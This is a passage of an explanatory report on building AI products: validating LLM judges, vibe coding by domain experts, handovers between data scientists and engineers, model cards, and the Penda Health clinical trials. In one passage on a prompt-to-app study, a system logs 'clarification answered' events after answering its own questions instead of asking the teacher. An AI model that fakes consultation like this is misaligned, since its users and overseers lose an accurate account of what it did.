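| 2 | The answer responds to urgent symptoms | "Swelling can be a sign of infection." The patient still doesn't know what to do |
| 3 | If the patient mentions a symptom on the dentist's list, the answer tells him to phone the clinic now | The patient writes on a Sunday, or about a swelling that went away last month |
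| 4 | If the patient has a listed symptom now, the answer starts by telling him to phone the clinic or, if it is closed, the emergency dental line | None so far |

The dentist has to write the list of symptoms, and some symptoms will need a different instruction. A patient who has trouble breathing, for example, should call an ambulance.

The judge gets examples along with the criterion. An answer passes if it starts with "Please phone the clinic now about the swelling" and then gives the price. It fails if it gives the price and then adds, "Do mention the swelling at your appointment." Near misses like this one are the most useful examples, because the judge needs to catch subtle failures as well as obvious ones.

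Before using the judge, the team tests it on the 200 answers it set aside, which the experts rate without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the experts fail 25 answers, and the judge fails 20 of those plus seven that the experts passed. The judge agrees with the experts on 94% of the answers, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 87.5%, because most answers are good. Separate rates for bad and good answers are more informative. The judge catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly fails 4% of the good ones. With only 25 bad answers, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

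These two rates also show how to read the judge's results once patients are using the assistant. Suppose 20 of the week's 1,000 answers are bad. The judge will catch about 16 of them and wrongly fail about 39 good ones, so it will report a failure rate of 5.5% when the true rate is 2%. The data scientist can correct for this:

true failure rate = (share the judge fails − share of good answers it wrongly fails) ÷ (share of bad answers it catches − share of good answers it wrongly fails)

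Here that is (0.055 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04), or about 2%.

The dentist can read the 55 failed answers in an hour instead of reading all 1,000. But the judge will pass about four bad answers a week, which may be too many when they concern swollen jaws. It would be safer for the software engineer to add a simple rule that shows the clinic's phone number above the answer whenever a message contains a word such as "swelling" or "bleeding", whatever the model writes.

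The team sends the 12 answers on which the judge and the experts disagreed back to the experts, without saying which verdict was whose. Some disagreements will turn out to be the experts' mistakes, others will show that the criterion doesn't cover a case, and the rest will be the judge's mistakes. If the team then rewrites the criterion or the judge's instructions, it needs new answers to test whether the new version works, because it fitted that version to the original 200. It also needs new answers whenever it switches the judge to a different model.

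The team should also document its work. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for documenting automated judges. The form covers what the criteria are meant to measure, how people validated them, what they leave out, and whether any borrowed from another setting still apply. For example, a hospital's rule that every answer must recommend seeing a doctor would not suit a dental clinic's chatbot, which may also get questions about parking.

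### Who decides what a good answer is

Researchers don't seem to have compared different ways of dividing this work, so the choice depends mostly on the costs and risks. At a minute per answer, rating the 200 answers would take the following time:

| Arrangement | Experts' time | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert has the final say | 3 hours 20 minutes | Quick, consistent decisions | Her personal habits become the product's rules |
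| A panel of five rates everything | 16 hours 40 minutes, plus meetings | Real differences of opinion come out | The panel agrees on wording too vague to test |
| An expert writes the prompt and rates the answers | 3 hours 20 minutes, plus the writing | Nobody has to translate for her | She marks her own work |

For most products, one expert with the final say is probably enough, provided that a second expert independently rates about 50 of the answers. If the two mostly agree, a panel would add little. A panel is worth convening when professionals disagree for good reasons, or when the product will serve several organizations with different rules.

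When several people grade, Shankar and colleagues suggest estimating each grader's accuracy and correcting for it. That works for careless mistakes, but it would be misleading for the two participants who disagreed about hashtags, because neither was inaccurate.

Experts can also write prompts. In *LLARS*, experts and developers edit a prompt together in real time and test it on a model. The system can run every combination of prompts, models and cases. For example, 50 email threads with two prompts and two models give 200 answers. People and automated judges rate these in random order without knowing which model or prompt produced them. In one earlier project, five professionals and an automated judge each rated 253 email subject lines that 11 models had written, to find the smallest model that was good enough.

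In interviews with the system's makers, the six experts said they could write prompts and rate answers without help. Testing a prompt directly gave them a feel for how to word the task. They and the three developers liked sharing a workspace instead of passing documents back and forth. The makers also report considerable time savings but didn't measure them. So far the system handles only single replies, not the whole conversations that the university's experts found most tedious to rate.

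*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* describes a more structured method and a controlled test of it. One of the five practitioners interviewed for the paper said that people could review answers only about once a month, and in between the teams relied mainly on gut feeling. In the proposed method, the user marks a wrong answer and gives a reason. A language model then writes three similar cases to test whether the reason holds more generally, and suggests a change to the prompt. The system adds all these cases to a test set and runs every new version of the prompt on it, so the user can see whether a fix has broken something else.

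Sixteen university students wrote prompts to filter comments by their own idea of what was acceptable. Each spent up to ten minutes with the full method and up to ten with a plain editor. They collected an average of 14 test cases with the full method and eight with the editor. About half of the cases from the full method exposed a mistake by the model, compared with a quarter of those from the editor. The students then labelled 20 real comments themselves. The prompts from the full method matched their labels better, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the editor.

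This is better evidence than interviews, though 0.69 still leaves many mistakes. The plain editor had no automatic suggestions, so the student test can't show how much the written reasons contributed. In a separate simulation that used fixed rules in place of people, one round of the full method raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, compared with 43% without the reasons and similar cases, which suggests that they matter. The students worked alone and made yes-or-no decisions, and some found even those hard for borderline comments. An expert assessing advice to a patient would face many more borderline cases, and might disagree with a colleague about them.

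### Experts who build without an engineer

An expert who can write a prompt can now also have a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on instruction, build the whole product. People often call this vibe coding. Basgen and Frain (2026) are optimistic about it in *Vibe Coding in Production*. Universities have many problems that are too small for an expensive project, and they suggest that the people who understand such a problem could build the software themselves in sixty hours.

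*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a Romanian specialist in educational management with no background in software built an app for organizing school trips. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed. She was unusually well prepared, because she had completed a course and built more than 20 smaller things first. She also wrote a specification and tested the result, which is much of what a product manager would have done.

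Other experts have had less success. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) examined six attempts to build teaching apps, made from three accounts at a workshop for educators in mid-2026. Two attempts produced apps that scored 95 on the system's automatic check, which had a pass mark of 60. But the check covered security and file structure, not whether the app did what the teacher had asked for. One teacher wanted a tool for discussing originality and AI use with students, but the system produced flashcards.

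The other four attempts came from a single account and produced nothing usable. The teacher submitted a detailed description of a science revision app, tried the same text again less than three minutes later, then spent over 20 minutes rewriting it and tried twice more. The error label, "package_structure", did not show what to change. The system logged events called "clarification answered", but it had answered its own questions almost immediately, without asking the teacher.

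Kadir and colleagues include people who helped develop the system, and they read its records without running the apps or learning what the three users thought of them. Six attempts are too few to show how often such tools fail, but they show how a teacher's idea can get lost when no person asks her what she means.

Experienced software engineers constantly ask such questions, which often annoys clients, but coding agents rarely ask them. In the real sessions analysed in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. If the practice manager asks for a tool that books emergency patients, an agent may assume that every clinic keeps the same slots free.

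A wrong assumption is most dangerous when the program appears to work. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three language models write 450 small programs for construction safety, such as a calculator for the clearance a worker needs below him in case he falls. About 85% of the programs ran, but about 45% of those, or roughly 170 programs, gave wrong results without any warning. The models invented missing values more often when the request was informal and vague.

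These figures are probably too pessimistic for 2026. Uddin used small, older models, gave them one try each, and had another language model write the requests in the style of safety managers, foremen and workers. An automated judge, with some human checking, assessed the results. Current agents test their own code and would avoid many of these errors, but they still lack information that nobody has given them, such as the length of a safety line.

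Experts may also find it hard to tell how good their software is. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 162 people who build software by prompting, from non-coders to professional developers. The groups had broadly similar opinions of their code's quality, although their ability to assess it differed greatly.

An expert can check the part she understands by working out some cases by hand before looking at the program's answers. Ten varied cases have a 94% chance of revealing at least one error if the program is wrong a quarter of the time, but will usually reveal none if it is wrong one time in fifty. She should therefore include the unusual cases that worry her most.

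Such cases won't reveal security problems. In *SWE-chat*, an automatic scanner found that code people left almost entirely to an agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code people wrote alone. The data came from users of coding agents in general, and a practice manager would be less likely than a programmer to notice such a problem.

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a review by clinicians who have tried it, offers colleagues without technical training a framework for vibe coding responsibly. The dental chain's practice manager could reasonably build a staff holiday calculator on her own, but if she builds an assistant that stores patients' messages, she should have an engineer examine it before any patient uses it. At the $800 a day used for the three-week test, two days of the engineer's time would cost $1,600.

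## Handing the model over to engineers and users

Suppose the dental chain's model passes its test by catching 60 of the week's 100 absentees with 150 calls. The software engineer connects it to the booking system, and the receptionists get their first lists. The names look plausible, but the lists catch only about 45 absentees a week, no more than phoning everyone who missed their previous appointment would.

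The trouble comes from one field, the number of appointments each patient missed in the past two years. In the data scientist's records, this field was empty for new patients, who miss appointments fairly often, so the model learned to associate an empty field with missed appointments. The engineer's link turns empty fields into zeros, a common precaution against crashes. New patients now get the same scores as established patients with perfect records, and no error message appears. If 50 of the 150 calls in the test went to new patients and reached 20 absentees, those 50 calls now go to people further down the list and reach perhaps five.

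The data scientist knew what an empty field meant and the engineer knew that his link filled it in, but neither had any reason to tell the other. Several field studies describe similar errors. How easily they arise depends partly on who does the engineering.

### Three ways to divide the engineering

Nahar and Lewis found three main arrangements in the 28 organizations they studied. (One more organization had a separate team that only put models into operation.)

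| Arrangement | Organizations | What the data scientists deliver | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code passed on | 4 | Code or a model file, which the product's engineers have to get running | Engineers rewrite code they don't fully understand |
| Model as a service | 18 | A running model that the product sends data to and gets predictions from | The model's builders lack either engineering or machine-learning skills |
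| One team for everything | 5 | The finished product | Too few people for all the work |

In two of the four organizations where data scientists handed over code, interviewees reported having to rewrite it. Engineers also had trouble when they knew too little about the model's context, or when nobody had packaged the code to run elsewhere.

When the model team provides the model as a service, the product's engineers don't have to read its code, but the model team has to keep the service running. Five of the 18 model teams consisted mostly of data scientists, and some of them struggled with the infrastructure. Seven consisted mostly of software engineers who had picked up some data science. In four of those, interviewees said engineers were building models without understanding enough machine learning.

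A single team doesn't have to hand the model over to another department, but a small team may lack whole professions, such as engineering. A data scientist on one such team urged his team lead to hire an engineer because he "didn't want this to be my main responsibility". Teammates don't always talk to each other either, as the isolated data scientist on the government health product found.

Data scientists worked in isolation under all three arrangements, and often didn't engage seriously with the others until it was time to connect the model. At one organization that used a service, the product team and the model team made different assumptions about the model's inputs. They found the problem late in the project, after a lot of back and forth.

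Interviewees at large technology companies expected every data scientist to be able to do engineering, while others preferred to hire engineers who knew basic data science. For a client the size of the dental chain, hiring such an engineer is probably more realistic, because the engineer will still be looking after the product after the data scientist has moved on.

### Weeks of meetings for one model

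Mailach and Siegmund found trouble getting models into everyday operation in 27 of their 73 recordings from 2020 to 2022. Only hype was a more common problem. One speaker described "weeks and meetings and emails" spent helping a colleague in another team start a model with the right weights, the numbers it had learned in training. When a new version was ready, they had to repeat the whole process.

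Releases took longest where the data science and product teams used different programming languages. The product team sometimes rewrote the entire model and had to check that the copy behaved like the original, while the data scientists spent their time answering questions instead of improving the model.

At one company, engineers and data scientists complained about each other daily. An engineer would say the model was crazy and too complicated, and a data scientist would answer, "it's dead easy, how can you not understand it?" Both may have been describing their experience accurately, since a model is much easier to follow for someone who has spent three months building it.

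Speakers blamed conflicting cultures and tools. Data scientists work more like researchers, and often don't test their code or follow the conventions that engineers rely on. Speakers also blamed gaps in skills on both sides. An engineer who doesn't understand how the model works has to ask the data scientist about every change, and a data scientist who has never run software for thousands of users can't anticipate those questions.

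Two kinds of software can help. A model registry stores each version of a model with its code, data and test results. A feature store calculates the model's inputs in one place, for both training and everyday use, which would have prevented the dental chain's error. Mailach and Siegmund think such tools ease the symptoms. Speakers also recommended mixed teams, or having a data scientist and an engineer work on the same code together. A feature store is probably more than a chain with one model needs. The data scientist and the engineer could instead go through every input together in a day, which would cost $1,600 at $800 a day each.

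Coding agents should have shortened the rewriting considerably since 2022, though not the questions about what the data mean.

### Friendly colleagues and wrong inputs

Such errors can happen even when the two sides get on well. In *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues (2024) studied a system that a university institute began building with Rio de Janeiro's state court in 2021 to settle legal disputes over simple consumer complaints against an electricity company. The model either proposes a settlement, including a sum for damages, or gives a reason why it can't.

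The six software engineers and two data scientists worked in separate groups, each with its own planning meetings. The groups agreed on how the model would connect to the rest of the system, and then each built its part. The researchers interviewed two people from each group. The interviewees spoke well of one another and had a shared chat for questions.

The groups also divided the documentation, with the engineers describing the data that went into the model and the data scientists describing what came out. But the engineers didn't know what the model needed. One couldn't judge whether the data were correct or which fields were optional, and said that problems "only appeared when we started testing".

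Other difficulties made this worse. Valid data took months to arrive, so the team started with invented data, which turned out to differ from the real data. When the system sent inputs in the wrong format, the data scientists built workarounds. Nobody properly documented a converter between the two parts. According to one engineer, the project's initial state was well described, but people didn't record or announce later changes, and the team discovered them "as system components stopped working".

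In a follow-up study, *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, Busquim, Araújo and colleagues (2024) asked five data scientists and two software engineers which tasks the two professions should do together. All seven agreed that the professions should work together to connect the model to the product, but all at least partly disagreed that they should choose the data together. One data scientist had noticed that engineers' attention "goes away very quickly" when he presented his algorithms and measurements.

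When a team chooses its data, somebody also decides what an empty field means. The engineer needs perhaps an hour with the data scientist at the end of this work, when she can explain the inputs she kept. He doesn't need to attend while she compares twenty possible ones.

The participants also rated six recommendations for each of seven tasks. Defining clear responsibilities was rated highest, with full agreement in 47 of 49 votes. This is sensible advice, but at the court each group was clearly responsible for half of the documentation, and the way they split it caused part of the trouble. It would have been better for the data scientists to describe the inputs the model needed and the engineers to describe the inputs the system could supply, and then to compare the two.

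*Communication Challenges and Practices in AI-based Software Systems* (Paiva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports on 15 interviews about everyday communication, again in Brazil. One developer had built a connection for a data format that the model didn't produce. In another project, the software team thought the model had to be retrained for every prediction, which would have made it seem impossibly slow. One interviewee's team communicated only at a regular meeting, and until then "each person made decisions on their own".

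These interviewees, too, recommended weekly meetings with minutes and recorded decisions, but a change can break something in the days between meetings. A short message before anyone changes an input takes less effort than a meeting and arrives in time.

### Mismatches

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) call such problems mismatches in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*. A mismatch occurs when a data scientist, a software engineer or a member of the operations staff (who keep the system running) makes a wrong assumption about part of the system, with bad consequences that sharing information would have avoided. The dental chain's zeros are a mismatch, but a shortage of data isn't, because sharing information couldn't have solved it.

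The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020. Two researchers independently judged whether each story met the definition, and a third settled disagreements. They ended up with 140 mismatches, involving 232 instances of missing information:

| Subject of the missing information | Share | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% | No test cases, or no description of inputs and outputs |
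| The computers it runs on | 16% | No record of the inputs behind a bad prediction |
| Task and purpose | 15% | The data scientist doesn't know the business goal |
| Raw data | 10% | Nobody recorded when or how somebody collected the data |
| The engineers' tools | 9% | The model and the product use different programming languages |
| Data in everyday use | 8% | No statistics to compare with the training data |
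| Training data | 6% | No account of how somebody prepared the data |

The shares are based on the gaps people remembered and don't measure how much damage each one did. Most interviewees were data scientists, though the researchers asked them about information they had failed to provide as well as information they had lacked. The study also can't show how many failures come from poor communication, because its definition excludes every problem that information couldn't have solved.

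A survey of 31 practitioners, 15 of whom had also given interviews, suggests one reason the trained model tops the list. All 16 data scientists rated the model's evaluation results as important or very important to share, compared with eight of the ten software engineers. All ten engineers gave test cases one of those ratings, as did 14 of the data scientists. The differences are small, but they fit the complaint of an engineer who never got "some reasonable test we could run" from the data scientists.

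Lewis and colleagues want the people in each role to describe their part of the system in a machine-readable format, so that a program could check the descriptions against one another. The program might check that the model needs no more memory than the computer has, or that the data in everyday use resemble the training data.

At the dental chain, new patients account for about a fifth of appointments, or 40 of the 200 on a typical day. That number would rarely fall below 25 or rise above 55 by chance. A program that checked for between 25 and 55 empty fields would find none on the first morning and alert the engineer. However, the researchers had not yet built their descriptions or tested them in companies when the paper came out, so their study is evidence of the problem but doesn't show whether the descriptions would solve it.

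### Model cards and FactSheets

In 2019, researchers at Google proposed a standard document called a model card, which describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it, how well it works for different groups of people, and where it shouldn't be used. IBM researchers proposed another, the FactSheet, at about the same time. It covers a whole AI service, including its safety and security, and they modelled it on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard.

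Both mainly help someone decide whether to use a model. Lewis and colleagues object that such documents neglect what engineers and operations staff need, and that programs can't read them. A card could give the dental model's accuracy for every age group without mentioning the empty field.

Many developers don't fill in model cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined nearly two million models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models. About 67% had a card. Half of the cards were shorter than about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Many of these models are probably experiments that nobody else was meant to use, so cards may be more common and longer for serious products.

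Cards also tend to be weakest on the information a buyer most needs. Earlier studies summarized in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that cards concentrate on a model's details, training data and intended use, and are poor on limitations and evaluation. Models also performed differently in independent use than their providers had claimed. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 500 models' cards, which found only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed.

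This matters more for products built on language models, because the builders may never meet the people who trained the model. They can't ask a colleague about what the model card leaves out, so they have to test the model on their own cases.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) proposes having a language model draft the model card. That should fill in empty headings, but a draft can't include a limitation that nobody recorded, and it may look more complete than it is. Some omissions are also deliberate. The same paper mentions a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

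Counting cards doesn't show whether anyone reads them. The court project provides a little evidence about whether documentation gets used. A data scientist who joined later said the early reports helped him understand the business faster. An engineer who also joined partway through didn't know at first that helpful documentation existed, and learned by asking questions. Walking each newcomer through the documents would take about an hour and would probably do more good than making them longer.

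### A note that would have caught the error

A handover note can be much shorter than a model card because it has one reader, the person who connects the model. The dental chain's might look like this:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Missed appointments | A whole number for the past 24 months at all twelve clinics. Leave it empty for new patients and never send 0 |
| Days since booking | Count from the day the patient booked. If the patient moved the appointment, count from the latest change |
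| Treatment | One of the 14 codes on the attached list. Send any other code as "other" and tell the data scientist |
| Test 1 | A new patient who booked a check-up 42 days ago gets a score between 0.30 and 0.40 |
| Test 2 | An established patient with the same booking and no missed appointments gets between 0.05 and 0.10 |
| Test 3 | The word "two" in place of a number produces an error and no score |
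| Changes | Whoever wants to change an input tells the other person first, and the engineer reruns the tests |

The first two tests would have exposed the error, because both patients would have got the same low score. But the engineer has to enter the patients in the booking system as fictional bookings. If he sends their data straight to the model, it bypasses the link that fills in the zeros, and both tests pass.

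The third test is there because data scientists often supply only correct examples. The engineers Lewis and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked cases with faulty or unusual inputs. They also needed acceptable ranges instead of exact answers, since a retrained model will give slightly different scores.

Writing the note and the tests would take the data scientist and the engineer perhaps half a day each, or $800 in total. The tests are more valuable because they run before every release and fail when something has changed, whereas a written description goes out of date without anyone noticing, as it did at the court.

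### Who tests the whole product

Even with a good note, somebody has to check that the complete product works. In many of the organizations that Nahar and Lewis studied, nobody was responsible for this. Several model teams considered their work finished when they had delivered an accurate model. Several product teams had no plans to test the complete system either, or tested it only when someone thought of it. Some established software companies left the testing to a department that had no experience with machine learning.

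Only 11 of the 28 organizations collected usage data, meaning automatic records of how the product behaves and what people do with it. Even then, the model team couldn't always see the data. Four interviewees relied on the product team to report problems, and many teams decided by intuition when to retrain a model.

Practitioners may underrate this task because the people who would do it are rarely present. In the survey by Lewis and colleagues, measurements from everyday use got more "not important" ratings than any other kind of information. Yet interviewees had given 20 examples of problems caused by a lack of such measurements. Few operations staff answered the survey, and most interviewees couldn't name anyone in that role on their team when asked.

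Without monitoring, a team may find a fault only by luck. One of Mailach and Siegmund's speakers described a developer whose model worked well until it went live. The developer later discovered "just by coincidence" that his training data had come from only one of several streams.

The dental chain could divide the duties like this:

| Check | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The tests in the handover note pass | Software engineer | Before every release |
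| The number of empty fields and unknown codes is normal | A program, which alerts the engineer and the data scientist | Every morning |
| The list catches about 60 absentees a week | Data scientist | For two weeks before the launch |
| Receptionists phone the people on the list | Product manager | Every week |
| Fewer chairs stay empty | Director | Every three months |

For the third check, the model produces its list every day but nobody sees it, which engineers call shadow mode. This is the best time to measure the model, because the phone calls haven't yet changed who turns up. If the list caught 45 absentees in the first week instead of 60, chance would be unlikely to explain the shortfall. At the chain's estimate of 20 filled chairs a week and $150 a chair, the two-week delay to the launch costs at most $6,000, and less if the receptionists keep using the simple rule.

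### When the users are experts

A product can pass all these checks and still not suit the people who have to use it. In 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google described what happened when nurses in Thailand began using a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. The model had done very well in earlier tests, but some clinics had no properly darkened room, and the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess. Slow internet connections held up the queue, and patients with rejected photographs might have to travel to a specialist another day.

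Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, spent longer adapting its software to the staff's working day. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship and often works without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officer's notes for possible mistakes.

The first version, introduced in February 2024, required the officer to click a button and choose what to ask about. Staff used it in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. The second version runs automatically and shows a green tick, a yellow bell the officer can ignore, or a red warning she has to acknowledge.

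Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe several adjustments that would have been hard to predict in an office:

- Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take it back, so the check now runs when she finishes a section of her notes.
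- Without the green tick, officers sat waiting in case a warning was on its way.
- The model gave red warnings for gaps in the medical history that were reasonable to point out but would have required a drastic change in how Penda's staff took notes. Penda made that threshold more lenient.
- When staff from Penda watched officers at work in every clinic, they found that the tool had become slow, because so many people were using it at once. Engineers got the average response below three seconds.

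Clinical staff wrote the specifications and acceptance criteria for the product and tested it with the IT team before launch. None of this required a better model. Penda preferred a fast model to slower ones that reasoned better, because advice is of little use after the decision has been made.

### What changed after coaching

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. In the study, 57 officers with the tool and 49 without handled nearly 40,000 patient visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

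During the first month, officers had some initial training but no further encouragement. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, both for officers who had the tool and for those who didn't, for whom it ran in the background without showing its warnings. Penda reviewed the warnings, found them mostly good, and concluded that staff weren't acting on them.

Penda then began coaching the officers. A respected colleague in each clinic showed the others how to use the tool, and managers discussed cases in which a warning had improved a patient's care. Penda also told each officer their rate of unresolved warnings and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda asked them to write during the visit. By the end, the share of visits with an unresolved red warning had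 fallen to 20% among officers with the tool, but was still 40% among the rest.

| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, or one fewer visit with an error in every 14. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance.

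Coaching probably explains part of the improvement, but the study can't show how much, because Penda was also revising the model's instructions and making the tool faster during the first month. Warnings didn't always appear that month, and an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had generated several red ones. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because the system didn't yet record whether officers had acknowledged a warning.

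Some of the improvement in the ratings may reflect better record-keeping, because the doctors judged written notes and the tool encouraged officers to write longer ones. This applies especially to the patient's history, where the reduction was largest. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), but since they didn't know which officers had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a difference than created one.

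All 36 officers with the tool who answered a survey said it improved care, but another 21 didn't answer. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool, compared with 13.0 without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, about 3.8% in the tool group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, and several of its employees were authors.

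### Did patients benefit?

A second trial, which began four days after the first study ended, was designed to find out. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

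The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. So the trial didn't show a benefit for patients, though it couldn't rule out a modest one.

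Experts rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, but officers prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever about as often as before. Some patients clearly benefited. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an officer described a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect that she said she would have missed. Cases like this are too rare to measurably change the results of a trial of under 10,000 patients. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000.

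The language model cost about four cents a patient, and patients spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may have come from the coaching, from officers getting used to the tool, or from a different way of measuring.

Penda added no incentives for using the tool during this trial, and officers often didn't follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Of the 1,000 warnings, officers followed 195 completely, 573 partly and 232 not at all. In 716 cases, the experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

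The earlier study included coaching and didn't find a clear benefit for patients either, so coaching might not have turned better notes into healthier patients. Some officers in the trial's control group may also have learned from the tool a few months before, which would have made the two groups more alike. A direct test of coaching would give the tool to every officer and coach only a random half of them.
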